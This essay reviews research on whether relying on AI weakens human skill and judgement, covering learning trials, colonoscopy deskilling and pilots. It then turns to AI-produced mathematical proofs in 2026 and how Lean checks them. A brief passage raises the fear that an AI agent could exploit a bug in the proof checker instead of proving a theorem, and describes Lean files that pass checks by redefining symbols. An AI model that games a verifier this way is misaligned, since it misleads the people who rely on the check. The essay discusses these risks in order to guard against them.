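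Researchers also struggle to keep a comparison group away from AI. In an early trial run, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. This cheating makes the two groups more alike, so a study can miss a real effect. Shen and Tamkin switched to another recruitment service and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

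Few experiments are good enough to test cause and effect, and those that Walker and colleagues reviewed for Stanford give little evidence about lasting effects. For example, a school would find almost no evidence on how two years with an AI tutor would affect 12-year-olds' algebra.

### People who stop trying

A short experiment can also find an effect on people who already have a skill. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 adults. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group could use GPT-5, which had been given the solutions, for the first 12 problems, then lost access without warning. On the last three problems, this group solved 57% and skipped 20%, while people who had never had the AI solved 74% and skipped 11%.

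Part of that gap came from a flaw in the design. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to screen out people who couldn't do fractions. With AI, even those people could get three right, so more of them stayed in the AI group. In a second trial, with 667 people, they decided whom to exclude using a test taken before anyone had AI. The AI group then solved 71% of the final problems and the comparison group 77%. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The better estimate of the harm is therefore 6 percentage points, about a third of the first result.

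Adults who learned fractions at school can't have forgotten them in a quarter of an hour. More likely, the AI group had practised less during the session, or didn't feel like working once the AI was taken away. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, so people had little reason to try hard. An official who has to decide whether a vaccine is safe has a much stronger reason, so the effect on her might be smaller.

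In the second trial, people who said they had mostly used the AI to get answers later solved 65% of problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints. Participants who had AI available but chose not to use it solved 89%, while the comparison group, which also worked without AI, solved 77%. The people who ignored the AI were evidently better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the short test at the start hadn't detected a significant difference. The people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way from those who asked for answers, so their higher score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

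Judgement often means working out which of several facts matter. Logic puzzles are a little closer to this than fractions, which have a standard method. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people put six objects in order using five clues. Participants first worked alone, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Those with help could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, at a small cost to their pay. This cost was randomly set higher for some people than for others.

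All three groups improved with practice. By the end, people without help placed 1.95 more objects correctly per minute than at the start, compared with gains of 1.66 for people with expensive help and 1.32 for people with cheap help. We would expect this order if help weakens learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no help passed only a lenient statistical test, which was for an effect in one direction and had a 10% risk of a false alarm. Afterwards, people who had been given cheap help were just as accurate as those who had never had help, but took about 112 seconds per puzzle rather than 92.

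The time people spent working on a puzzle before asking for help predicted their improvement better than the number of times they asked. After accounting for that effort and for people's initial ability, Wu and colleagues found no link between the number of requests and improvement. But they didn't assign people to try for longer, so the most motivated may have both tried longer and learned more. Wu and colleagues also overestimated how well people would do without help when they judged by people's speed with it. A ministry that judges its officials by their AI-assisted work will probably overrate their ability to work without AI.

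Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same problem over a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming practice and contest website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao checked which of them qualified for major competitions that supervise entrants in person and ban AI. Two programmers can submit equally good AI-assisted solutions to the website even if only one of them has learned anything. The results fit the idea that people who use AI alongside practice qualify for the supervised competitions, while people who use it instead of practising do not. However, AI use was not randomly assigned, so talented programmers may simply be more likely both to practise alongside using AI and to qualify.

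### Doctors who had the skill already

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

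The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

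The study measured doctors' unaided performance before and after their centres introduced AI, but did not compare them with similar centres that went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas even without the new software.

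The patients' median age also fell, from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over but in only 15% of younger ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the fall in detection remained. But they could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. The gastroenterologist Margaret Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that they had no data on how long doctors spent looking while withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect what they find.

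Chance could also have exaggerated the result. A centre with an unusually high detection rate over three months will probably have a lower one over the next three, with or without AI. The centre with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had it. If the software helps, something else must have lowered the rate. The patients or workload could have changed, or doctors could have become less attentive even on days when they had AI.

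The number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20%, close to the 21% fall in the main measure. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports a common objection that the fall in this count wasn't statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the count varies more from patient to patient than the main measure does, so chance is harder to rule out even though the two falls are similar. The number of advanced adenomas stayed level, which is better evidence that doctors were still finding the most dangerous growths.

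A Norwegian study found no clear loss of skill among doctors after they stopped using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After allowing for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that this less experienced group was about as likely to find a polyp after the AI period as before it.

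This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval includes both a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so the study could have missed a loss of 5 points. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI. This study, too, had no comparison group without AI.

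Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results could be right, because the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors merely search less carefully while they are used to AI, they could recover once it is gone. Osmani also doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the Polish doctors may just have changed their habits. If so, a hospital whose software failed for an afternoon would still have a problem, since its doctors would have no time to readjust, but it would need to remind them to look carefully rather than retrain them.

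Researchers could settle the matter by introducing AI at randomly chosen hospitals, delaying it at the others, and testing how doctors at all of them perform without it over the same months. Nobody seems to have done this. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) searched four databases in the summer of 2026 for research on AI and doctors' diagnoses. The Polish study is the only one in the review that tested doctors' unaided performance after they had used AI, and Sánchez treats it as a reason for further research, not as proof.

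Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from working out what is wrong with a patient. Sánchez found one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial tested doctors while they had the AI, so it can't show whether their own reasoning would suffer after a year of using it.

### What pilots forget

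Research on pilots has tested physical skill separately from the judgement that goes with it. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Even pilots who said they rarely practised could read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without the map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

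Those are the parts of flying that need thought, and the aircraft's computers normally handle much of that work. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally engaged while supervising the automation, but their minds tend to wander when the automation is flying. Only sixteen pilots took part, and nobody had tested them before they began flying automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. Margondai and colleagues nevertheless consider this research the best-established model of how automation affects skill.

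If they are right, the hand-flying practice that regulators encourage would help more if pilots also had to plan the route and find faults themselves. A health ministry could make a similar mistake by having officials fill in vaccine trial forms by hand while AI still decided which evidence mattered, because the officials would be practising the skill they were least likely to forget.

### Surveys and other weak evidence

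Many claims about AI and thinking are based on what people report about themselves. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey of 319 office workers, who reported thinking less critically on tasks for which they had more confidence in the AI. Another study found that people who used AI tools more did worse on measures of critical thinking. These results could mean that AI weakens judgement, or that people who dislike analysis use AI more. Someone who checks a reliable tool less often may also be using their time well.

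People are also poor judges of their own skill. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 157 first-year medical students working with simulated patients, in which at least 95% overestimated their performance. In the Turkish experiment, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam but did not think they had learned less. The programmers who worked without AI correctly said that they had learned more, but we can't tell from a survey alone which respondents are right.

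Following the same people for longer doesn't solve this without a comparison group. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed between 21 and 36 volunteers at a German university campus three times over six months. The share using AI every day rose from 52% to 96%. The study also reports accuracy falling from 95% on the easiest type of problem to 48% on the hardest, which isn't a decline over time. Hümmer and colleagues say the design can't establish causes.

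The same caution applies to evidence that technology helps. Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. Using technology may keep the mind active, but the link may also arise because people whose memory is failing stop using it.

### When AI teaches and when it weakens

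People's judgement seems to depend more on whether they do some of the reasoning themselves than on whether they use AI. An official can make sure she does some by writing her own assessment of a vaccine trial before she reads the AI's. The results on effort in the logic puzzles support that habit, though they don't prove that it works. Trying first may not be necessary, though. The two programmers with the best quiz scores had AI write the code, then asked it questions until they understood the code.

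People also need feedback on their own attempts, not just the right answer. In the fractions experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a mistake, but people who copied the AI's answers made few mistakes to learn from. Colonoscopy software marks a polyp as soon as the camera shows it, often before a trainee has a chance to find it. That may be why less experienced Norwegian doctors, who found more polyps with the software, showed no lasting benefit from it. Go professionals, by contrast, could choose a move first and then compare it with the program's.

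Feedback can also do harm if it is wrong. Tsim and colleagues use the term *mis-skilling* for learning a faulty skill that looks real. A Go program is almost always a better judge of a move than its pupil, and a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But an official may wait years to find out whether a vaccine policy was right. Until then she has only the AI's opinion to compare with her own, and if both make the same mistake, their agreement will make her more confident in it.

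People who already have a skill are at less risk of losing it in the short run. The school studies of calculators also suggested this, since those pupils still had ordinary arithmetic lessons. But the skill has to be the one the task requires. In the programming experiment, even people with at least seven years' experience learned less about Trio when they had AI, because they were still beginners with that library. A doctor with 30 years' experience would be in a similar position with a new disease, as would any official whose work AI was changing faster than they could learn it.

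Meeting these conditions takes time, which an employer may not want to pay for. If an official needs three hours to assess a trial and AI needs a minute, her first attempt takes up almost all the time spent on the assessment. She will probably skip it when she is busy unless somebody has set aside time for it.

### From months to decades

These experiments were too short to show what AI will do to a profession, let alone a civilisation. People used AI for anywhere from about 10 minutes in the fractions experiments to several months in the hospitals. Extending the trend in a straight line gives absurd results. If Polish doctors kept losing 6 percentage points every three months, they would find no adenomas after about 14 months. An early fall may level off, reverse or speed up, and a study that ends after three months can't show which.

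Studies of existing experts could also miss the most important change, which is that newcomers may never learn to work without AI. Suppose careers last 40 years, the same number of people enter a profession each year, and from now on no newcomer learns this skill. After ten years a quarter of the profession would lack it, and after 20 years half would. Yet every test of the experienced members could show no decline, because none of them had lost the skill. The experiments with pupils and programmers, although much shorter, are therefore more relevant to questions about effects over decades than those with veteran doctors.

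Even a perfect randomised trial could miss some of the harm, because both groups use the same textbooks, teachers and websites. If AI causes a community to produce less shared knowledge, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, both groups will get worse together, and comparing them won't reveal the decline. Trials can also make the future look worse than it will be, because they leave out society's response. A hospital that notices its doctors missing adenomas can change their training, and a profession can require exams taken without AI.

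*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a related gap in the data. Experiments can test whether people have learned something, but only in small numbers. AI companies can see how enormous numbers of people use their products, but not what those people can do without the products. The paper warns that a large loss of skill could go unmeasured, but does not argue that one has already happened.

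The technology is also changing. The programmers used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and some spent several minutes working out how to phrase a question, which may have helped them learn. Shen and Tamkin expect agents that need no such questions to reduce learning more. By the end of a ten-year study of trainees, the AI they started with will be long out of date.

The experiments support the more limited conclusion that people who let AI do the thinking while they are still learning usually learn less. Whether this would leave a society unable to judge for itself depends on how many people do it, for how long, and whether anyone tests them without AI. Medical schools and ministries could give each year's newcomers the same kind of test without AI. Within five years they would know whether each group was weaker than the one before, though they would still have to work out how much of the change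 was due to AI.

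## Mathematics in 2026: can people understand what they no longer discover?

Mathematicians can find out much sooner than officials whether they are right, because a computer program can check that each step of a proof follows from the assumptions and earlier steps. Mathematics is therefore the clearest test of whether people can keep up with discoveries that AI makes. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. Programs confirmed many of the proofs, but people still had to work out what the proofs meant.

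### From fluids to prime numbers

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede date the year's first breakthrough to May, when AI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had been open for 80 years. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that on 1 August OpenAI published ten results on problems open for at least a decade, each with a proof that a computer could check.

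On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of six Millennium Prize problems still open. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for each of the original seven in 2000. The problem concerns the equations for the flow of fluids, and Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's mathematicians had directed 10,000 AI agents at it. The agents found a case in which the equations "blow up", meaning that a quantity such as the fluid's speed grows beyond any limit in a finite time. Their solution uses an outside force acting on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

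OpenAI released hundreds more results on 6 October. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about computer-checked proofs, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London counts 722 papers and notes that three have since been retracted because of a sign error. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a different count of 377 results, most of which took a single prompt.

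The Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Bernhard Riemann formulated this hypothesis about the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) in 1859. Mathematicians have a good approximation for the number of primes up to a given size, and the hypothesis limits its error. For example, there are 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the approximation is off by at most about 1.1 million. Riemann expressed this through the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is large enough. Mathematicians extend the function to almost all complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis says that wherever the function equals zero, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the real part of s is exactly 1/2.

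On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced in a four-page note that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. He released an archive of computer code in 14 parts instead of a paper. In *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Maier (2026) describes the archive as 175,187 files with about 17 million lines and no comments. It contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (smaller results used in a proof).

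### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's archive is in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 and that more than 700 people have since contributed to Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that any new proof can use.

Even the theorem that 2 + 2 = 4 needs definitions before a computer can check it. Lean builds the whole numbers from 0 and an operation S that gives the next number, so 2 is S(S(0)). Two rules then define addition:

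n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The second rule turns 2 + 2 into S(2 + 1) and then into S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule turns that into S(S(2)), which is 4. In Lean the whole theorem takes one line:

`theorem small : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes before the `:=` and the proof comes after. Here the proof is `rfl`, which makes Lean compute both sides and check that they are equal. If the statement were 2 + 2 = 5, Lean would reject the line.

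A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, unlike a calculator adding 2 and 2. Take the theorem that 0 + n = n for every n. The first rule has the zero on the right, so having it on the left needs a proof. When n is 0, the first rule gives 0 + 0 = 0. Now suppose 0 + k = k for some number k. By the second rule, 0 + S(k) = S(0 + k) = S(k), so the theorem also holds for the next number. It therefore holds for 1, then for 2, and for every number after that.

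Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It checks a proof of 17 million lines the same way as this one, so people can know a proof is valid without understanding it or trusting its author.

Until recently, people had to translate proofs by hand into a form that computers can check. Translating Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack balls, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

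### What the check leaves to people

Buzzard suggests asking four questions about a Lean proof, especially if AI wrote it. Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Computers can answer all of these except the first, although the size of the code can make this difficult. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he declined to vouch for it until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

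The kernel is a program too, so it can contain bugs. Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people feared an agent would exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, since such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof of its reliability. Lean's kernel and four independent checkers, including Breitner's, accepted the Riemann proof. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared their "full confidence" in it.

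A human reader still has to check that a formal statement means what it is supposed to mean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard shows a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero, which makes it false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. Making a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem may then exist. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, wrote small Lean files that seem to prove falsehoods such as 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the files passed every automated check, and only someone who read the definitions could see the trick. If a file defined the symbol 5 to mean 4, for instance, Lean would correctly accept 2 + 2 = 5.

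The Riemann proof is fairly safe from this problem because people had already written the formal statement. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described adding it to Mathlib in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, more than a year before Alpöge's announcement. Afterwards, volunteers reread the definitions, and two programs confirmed that the archive proves exactly that statement.

Other statements are much harder to read. The start-up Axiom Math used AI to produce a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem.

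People also have to check what a "Lean-verified" label covers. OpenAI's October release came with Lean code for 290 results, but for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a hurried reader could easily assume so. The code for one paper on a problem from 1960 proves a corollary, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself, rather than the main theorem.

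Even a complete formal proof may not confirm the written proof that accompanies it. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't match the written proof. The theorem is still true, since Lean accepted a proof of it, but someone who studies the written version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked. The mathematician Emily Riehl said on the radio programme Science Friday that if an AI writes a proof in ordinary language that people can't follow, there is an argument for throwing it away and asking for a formal one.

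### Finding out why the Riemann hypothesis is true

Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could recreate the result from its idea. If someone claims that 131 × 137 is four million, Buzzard knows this is wrong without multiplying, because two odd numbers can't have an even product. A calculator would give the correct answer, 17,947, but the same reasoning also rules out an even answer for any other pair of odd numbers.

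By this standard, nobody understood the Riemann proof when it came out. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of it. Four days later, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Experts knew roughly where the argument came from. Sergei Stepanov had found a way to prove a related hypothesis, about curves in a simpler number system, using polynomials with a zero repeated many times at a single point. The polynomial (x − 1)³, for example, has a threefold zero at x = 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating one through a long chain of operations called theta lifts. A specialist could work out from this where to start reading, but nobody could recreate the proof from it.

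In his note, Alpöge gave the length of the written version as more than 250,000 pages, but on 23 November he admitted that this was a joke and that he had padded the text. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages. One person reading 20 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need 12 years to finish. Twelve people could split the pages and finish in a year, but none of them would have read the whole proof.

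Mathematicians therefore need a shorter proof, and Alpöge expects them to find one. AI-written formal proofs often contain a lot of waste. People pruned the code for a theorem about packing spheres in 24 dimensions from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000. A proportional cut would still leave nearly 7 million lines of the Riemann proof, so pruning alone won't make it readable. Someone has to find the main ideas and build a new argument around them. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects this to take years, according to Torres.

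The work had started by early December. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about the proof. The turnout shows that experts want to understand the proof, but not how far they have got.

Earlier results in the same field give some grounds for optimism. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a concise version for experts. Three weeks after the announcement, Lamzouri gave a talk on it in Bonn for a general mathematical audience. In October AI proved the quasi-Riemann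 hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros stay a fixed distance from one edge of the region where they could lie. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts unpacked that proof as well.

People can sometimes understand mathematics they didn't discover, and quite quickly. But the August proof extended decades of human work that specialists already knew, whereas Terence Tao's first impression was that the November proof draws on several large areas of mathematics. Few people know all of those areas well.

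AI can also help people check each other's work. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to find problems in it. A proof isn't necessarily sound just because a person wrote it and other people can read it.

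Mathematicians can use the Riemann hypothesis without knowing why it is true. Thousands of published results that assume it no longer depend on an unproved guess. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formal proof to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors. But people need to understand how the new method works to apply it to a different problem or to judge which problem it might solve next. Otherwise, they would have to rely on AI to decide which questions are worth pursuing.

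### What is a proof for?

Bill Thurston, whom Bessis quotes on clarity and understanding, explained his position in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) using the controversy over the four-colour theorem. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. Thurston thought the critics mostly accepted the theorem but wanted to understand why it was true, which they didn't learn from thousands of cases checked by computer.

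As a young man, he proved one dramatic result after another about foliations, which divide a space into layers, faster than he explained them, and other mathematicians began to leave the subject. Later he put more effort into helping people understand his ideas about geometry, and a large community grew around them. This is only one mathematician's account of two subjects, but it suggests that a very strong prover can drive people out of a field even if all the theorems are correct.

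De Toffoli and Duede argue, more radically, that a proof has to be something people can share and follow, and that it should give them insight. By that definition the Lean archive is not yet a proof, so the Riemann hypothesis would still be open. This doesn't fit how mathematicians treat the result, since they can now safely build on it. It seems clearer to say that the hypothesis has a proof that people don't yet understand.

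Aaronson thinks the important change is in who proves theorems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying, after the Navier–Stokes result, that human mathematicians are "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers. He did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again. Thurston's position is compatible with this, because people can be outdone at proving theorems and still be needed to explain them. But when Thurston wrote, the person who found a proof could usually explain it, so mathematicians could reward the discovery and get the explanation too.

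In his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao called for mathematicians to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for "digesting" proofs, for example by explaining them, reviewing them and replacing the first proof with the right one. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) adopts his description of a move from scarce proofs to abundant ones. Avigad, Barak and Bessis expect mathematicians to value digesting proofs more. But this work will only support careers if universities hire people for doing it.

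The disagreement over AI's place in mathematics became public before the autumn's results. The Leiden Declaration appeared in June 2026. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, issued a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September, and more than 7,000 people signed it within a week. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the medallists' objections will seem less convincing over time. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that the meaning of understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups covers thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb, and a whole community may likewise have to interpret what an AI produces.

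Nguyen's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks each mathematician must understand every proof personally. But whoever wrote each part of the original classification had understood it, whereas when the Riemann proof appeared, there were large parts that no person had understood. A community can divide up the reading, as it did with the classification, only if it has enough readers.

Mathematicians discussed these questions at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, on 29 October. More than 300 people attended, according to the society's notice, reproduced in Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), and at least 750 more watched online. Ben Green of Oxford, who organised the meeting with Jonathan Keating, saw the potential for a golden age but said that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The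 end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*. The speakers considered human understanding, publishing, recognition and the prospects of young researchers. The society's summary records a range of views but no common position.

In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the possible risk from AI to humanity's existence. Green (2026) argues in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* that mathematicians can see the speed of progress very clearly and independently of what AI companies say. They are well placed to judge how fast AI has improved at mathematics, but that doesn't make them experts on how it will behave.

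Mathematicians also disagree about how much existing mathematics to translate into Lean, and how fast. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but warn that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage. A summit of 32 mathematicians at Harvard recommended that formal proof supplement existing practice, with subject experts in charge of the shared libraries (Harvard CMSA, *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI*, 2026). Experts are needed because Lean cannot check whether a definition is the intended one. If AI writes a library's definitions and nobody reads them, a mistake in one could change the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and Lean would still accept them all.

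### Who will be able to read the proofs?

Understanding AI's proofs takes trained people. Coda Story reports that mathematicians worry students aren't learning properly and won't find jobs after graduating. If a lack of jobs puts students off, fewer people will learn to read the proofs.

Others put the danger more strongly. Tasmin Chu, a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology, wrote in August that language models threaten the existence of the mathematical community (quoted in Coda Story). The mathematician Daniel Litt told a journalist he saw a chance that human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Two days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Ken Ono, who had left his university for Axiom Math, told an audience at Berkeley that students might graduate into a profession that no longer existed. The audience responded angrily,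 and one member said he wasn't sure what he was supposed to take away from the talk.

Jobs are only part of the problem, because mathematicians learn largely by struggling with questions they can't yet answer. For example, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) describes how Timothy Gowers, aged about 11, tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wanted to show that two neighbouring cubes never differ by a cube, so he wrote out some differences. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which all differ by 6. He tried higher powers and found a general rule. If you list the nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually reach a row in which every number is n × (n − 1) × … × 1.

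He didn't prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he learned a lot from trying. A child with the same question in 2026 could get a complete answer from AI in seconds and never write down the differences. Doctoral students face the same temptation with harder problems. Etingof and Gerovitch say that AI can now produce a decent research result within an hour, with little or no human help. A student who hands that work to AI may finish a thesis without learning to read other people's.

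Gowers's story also suggests a way round this difficulty. Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, but Gowers didn't know that, so the existing solution did him no harm. A beginner only needs a problem whose answer they haven't seen. Even if AI solves every problem suitable for beginners, those problems will still be useful for teaching, as long as beginners try them first.

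The judgment a student learns from real research is harder to replace. A student working on an exercise knows that a solution exists and that it probably uses the latest chapter. A researcher has to decide whether a problem is worth the time, whether the statement is true, and when to give up. AI-written proofs may offer a partial substitute. A student could take one lemma from the Riemann archive, try to prove it unaided, compare the attempt with Claude's proof, and write a version that other students can follow. The archive has 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but an expert would have to pick out the few that students could learn from.

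Such a thesis would train a reader and help people understand the proof, as long as an oral examination showed that the student could use the ideas without AI.

The Harvard summit recommended that universities and funders prioritise training and supporting young mathematicians, and reward more kinds of work. Whether that produces enough readers depends on how quickly it happens. The people who can best explain the Riemann proof learned number theory before AI could do it, and those who will replace them in 30 years are choosing their subjects now.

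### From proofs to political decisions

Suppose a health ministry decides that nobody under 65 should get a scarce vaccine until everyone 65 or older has been offered it. Programmers could write this rule in a formal language and prove that the booking software always follows it. The ministry would still need medical evidence to show that people over 65 are at the greatest risk, and it would still have to decide whether age is a fair basis for the queue, which is a choice of goals. Political decisions mostly depend on questions like these, which formal proof cannot settle.

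Some of the mathematicians' habits would still be useful. People had stated the Riemann hypothesis in Lean before Claude proved it, so nobody could adjust the question to suit the answer. A ministry could write down what its vaccine plan has to achieve before it sees the AI's proposal. It would need to revise those goals more often than mathematicians revise a theorem, since new evidence about a disease can change what people want. If the AI supplied both the goal and the plan, officials would have to examine the goal as carefully as mathematicians must examine Axiom's 5,600 lines of definitions.

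Using several checkers carries over less well from mathematics to other decisions. Different programmers wrote the programs that accepted the Riemann proof, and the programs all applied the same exact rules of logic. Five AI systems that approve a vaccine plan may all have learned from the same flawed studies, and they have no exact rules to apply.

Mathematicians can also take ten years to understand the Riemann proof with little harm, because it will be just as valid then. But a vaccine plan may work only while the virus spreads in a certain way or while most people trust their doctors, and an official who doesn't know why the plan should work can't tell when those conditions have ended. A lack of understanding is therefore more dangerous in government than in mathematics. Mathematicians can use Lean to check that a result is correct without knowing why it is, but an official usually has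 to judge a plan by examining the reasons for it.

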